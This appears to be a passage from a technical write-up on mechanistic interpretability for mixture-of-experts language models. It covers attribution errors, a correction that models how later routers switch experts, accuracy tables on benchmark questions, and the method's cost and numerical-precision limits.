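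Fixing the experts also changes what the attributions measure. They divide up the effect of moving from the baseline to the real text while the real text's experts run throughout, so they leave out any effect on the output of switching to those experts. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know how the selected experts processed the text, but not for one who wants to know why the text led to this output rather than another.

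Attributions with a completeness error can still rank the input tokens usefully. Nguyen removed tokens in order of their attributions with free selection, and the output fell faster than with random orders for 91% of the generated tokens. Restoring tokens in that order beat random orders for 78%. Random orders are a weak baseline, but the ranking's performance was also only weakly correlated with the size of the completeness error (−0.26 and −0.22).

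### Predicting the effect of replacing experts

Xu and colleagues wanted to predict effects with the routers left free. They replaced experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B at the last token of a multiple-choice question. Counting from zero, they edited layers 27, 31 and 35 in Qwen and layers 17, 21 and 25 in Gemma. All of these are in the second half of each model, since Qwen has 40 layers according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Comparison* and Gemma has 30 according to its Hugging Face model card.

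Each edit replaced a layer's selected expert ranked 1st, 4th or 8th with one of the 16 highest-scoring unselected experts. That gives 48 possible replacements per layer and 117,648 ways to edit one, two or all three layers. Any of the three layers left unedited kept its original experts, and all other layers selected experts normally.

Xu and colleagues predicted the change in the logit difference between the correct answer and its strongest competitor. They gave both models the same 158 questions: 56 from MMLU-Pro, 52 from SuperGPQA and 50 from Humanity's Last Exam. For each question, they compared these predictions with real runs for nine single replacements and four combinations.

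Using gradients requires a continuous path between two expert sets, so they ran both the original and the replacement experts at each edited layer and gradually shifted from the original experts' output to the replacements' output. Their main baseline is Zhang and Wang's second-order estimate with five steps along this path. Routers in later layers select experts afresh at each step, so the baseline includes slopes from different expert sets but leaves out the jumps between them.

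### A model of the later routers

Xu and colleagues add an estimate of the effects of the later switches. They first run the unedited question and record the router scores and the experts' outputs, including those of candidates that the router didn't select. They also compute how a small change in each layer's output would affect the later router scores and the logit difference. From these records they build a simplified response model that they can use for any of the replacements on that question.

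The response model processes the layers in order. Let $q_l$ be the original router scores at layer $l$, $d_l$ the predicted change in them, and $g_l$ the rule that turns scores into expert weights, with zero for unselected experts. The calculation uses three formulas:

$$r_l = g_l(q_l + d_l) - g_l(q_l) - L_l d_l$$

$$d_m = \sum_{l < m} H_{ml}\, r_l, \qquad R = \sum_l U_l\, r_l$$

The first step compares the new expert weights with the old ones and subtracts $L_l d_l$, the change that a linear estimate already covers. The remainder $r_l$ includes the effect of any switch in the selected experts. The second step uses the recorded outputs and derivatives, combined in $H_{ml}$, to predict how these remainders change the scores of a later router $m$. That router may then select different experts too, which affects the layers after it. The third step adds up the effects on the logit difference.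 At an edited layer, $g_l$ uses the imposed experts, which starts the process.

They evaluate the response model twice for each replacement, once with the later routers free to switch and once with the later expert sets fixed. The final prediction is

$$\text{one-step second-order estimate} + R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{fixed}}$$

For example, suppose one later layer runs a single expert, which adds 0.2 to the logit difference. If the replacement is predicted to switch that layer to an expert that adds 0.5, and no other layer changes, the correction is +0.3. If no later router switches, the two evaluations are equal and the correction is zero.

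The correction is still an approximation because it uses the experts' outputs on the original hidden states. An expert newly selected after a large edit receives a different hidden state and may produce a different output. But Xu and colleagues did not fit any part of the formula to the measured effects, so its accuracy doesn't come from calibration on the test questions.

### Accuracy

The table gives the average absolute error in logits.

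| Model and questions | Predicting no change | Gradient only | Five-step baseline | With correction | Reduction from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 0.122 | 0.068 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 60% |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.019 | 63% |
| Qwen, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.077 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 62% |
| Gemma, MMLU-Pro | 0.300 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.060 | 47% |
| Gemma, SuperGPQA | 0.226 | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.041 | 43% |
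| Gemma, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.276 | 0.103 | 0.065 | 0.051 | 22% |

On Qwen, the five-step baseline is barely better than the gradient alone, so curvature explains little of the error there. The correction helps in all six cases. The smallest gain, 0.015 logits with a standard error of 0.009, is also the least certain.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether better estimates lead to better choices of what to investigate. For 24 of the questions, they used each method to pick the five most influential of 32 combinations of replacements at two or three layers. On Qwen, the picks included 63.3% of the true top five with the baseline and 79.2% with the correction. On Gemma, the share rose from 78.3% to 83.3%, a gain of 5.0 points with a standard error of 4.5. Random picks would include 15.6% on average.

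As another comparison, Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each replacement in a combination separately and added up the results. This method found 69.2% of the top five on Qwen and 76.7% on Gemma. The new predictor found more on both models without using any measured effects.

### Fixing the later experts

The most informative experiment tests what caused the baseline's errors. Xu and colleagues ran the same 32 combinations in the real models, keeping the later expert sets fixed but letting those experts' weights and all other computations change.

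| | Qwen, free | Qwen, fixed | Gemma, free | Gemma, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's average error | 0.0553 | 0.000249 | 0.1215 | 0.001385 |
| Average absolute effect | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |

Fixing the later experts reduced the baseline's error by a factor of about 220 on Qwen and 90 on Gemma, and the error fell on every question. The effects kept 91.2% of their average size on Qwen and 92.8% on Gemma, so smaller effects explain little of the drop in error. The baseline handles attention, normalisation and the experts' own nonlinearity almost perfectly in these tests. It fails when later routers can switch experts, and at least one router did so in 91.5% of Qwen's combinations and 83.5% of Gemma's.

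Using more steps barely reduced the error. On eight combinations per question, going from 5 steps to 20 lowered it from 0.05692 to 0.05691 on Qwen and from 0.1152 to 0.1134 on Gemma. For a smooth function, the maximum error would have fallen 16-fold.

The 91.2% comes from comparing two averages of absolute values, without accounting for how the effect of each intervention changed, so it is not the share of the effect that bypasses switching. Suppose a replacement changes the logit difference by +0.10 with free routing and by −0.09 with the later experts fixed. The second effect is 90% as large as the first, but the switches contributed +0.19.

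The average absolute difference between the two effects of the same intervention is a better measure of the switching effect. It was 0.0583 on Qwen and 0.1233 on Gemma, or 54% and 31% of the average size of the total effect. These percentages aren't shares of the total effect either. On Qwen, 91% and 54% add up to well over 100%, so the switching effect must sometimes have been in the opposite direction to the rest of the effect.

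The average switching effects are also nearly the same size as the baseline's errors of 0.0553 and 0.1215. This is what one would expect if the baseline were predicting only the effect with fixed experts.

The experiment covers only a small part of each network. At most ten later layers could switch experts, all at the last token. An edit to an earlier layer or token could cause many more switches, and the response model would need a longer chain of approximations to account for them.

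### Cost and numerical precision

The predictor currently takes longer than the runs it is meant to replace. For 32 combinations on Qwen, preparing the response model took 67.3 seconds and the second-order estimates took 44.3 seconds, while running all 32 interventions directly took 2.33 seconds. The predictor would still be slower with more combinations, because the second-order estimate alone takes about 1.4 seconds per combination, compared with 0.07 seconds for a direct run.

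The response model without the second-order estimate might be more practical, since it needs only the recorded values once it is ready. If using it then took almost no compute, it would need less total compute than direct runs after about 920 combinations on Qwen. Running all 117,648 possible edits directly would take about 2.4 hours per question. The response model alone found 71.7% of the top five combinations on Qwen, more than the five-step baseline, but only 65.0% on Gemma, less than the baseline.

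The main results also depend on high numerical precision. Xu and colleagues obtained them with 32-bit numbers. In their earlier measurements on MMLU-Pro, which used bfloat16, the correction reduced the error by only 6% on Qwen (from 0.128 to 0.120) and 14% on Gemma (from 0.163 to 0.140), compared with 60% and 47% in the main results. Rounding switches nearly tied experts and also adds small errors to every score, so a method that predicts switches from exact scores loses some of its advantage.

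### Adding a few exact measurements

Another approach is to run some of the interventions and use them to correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for many components have the same sign on a given prompt. They measure a small sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to the estimates for all the others. If the true effects in the sample exceed the estimates by a median of 0.01, they add 0.01 to every other estimate. They use the remaining runs to check the components with the largest estimates.

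In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. Errors also tend to recur when the same component processes similar prompts. Learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts reduced the error in its estimated average effect on factual completion by 75% to 79%.

Those tests used only models without routed experts. Errors caused by switches may be less regular, because one replacement can just barely change a later router's selection while a similar one just fails to. The median error would then be a poor guide to the error for either replacement. A researcher could do exact runs only for interventions where the response model predicts a later switch, and use the gradient estimate for the rest.
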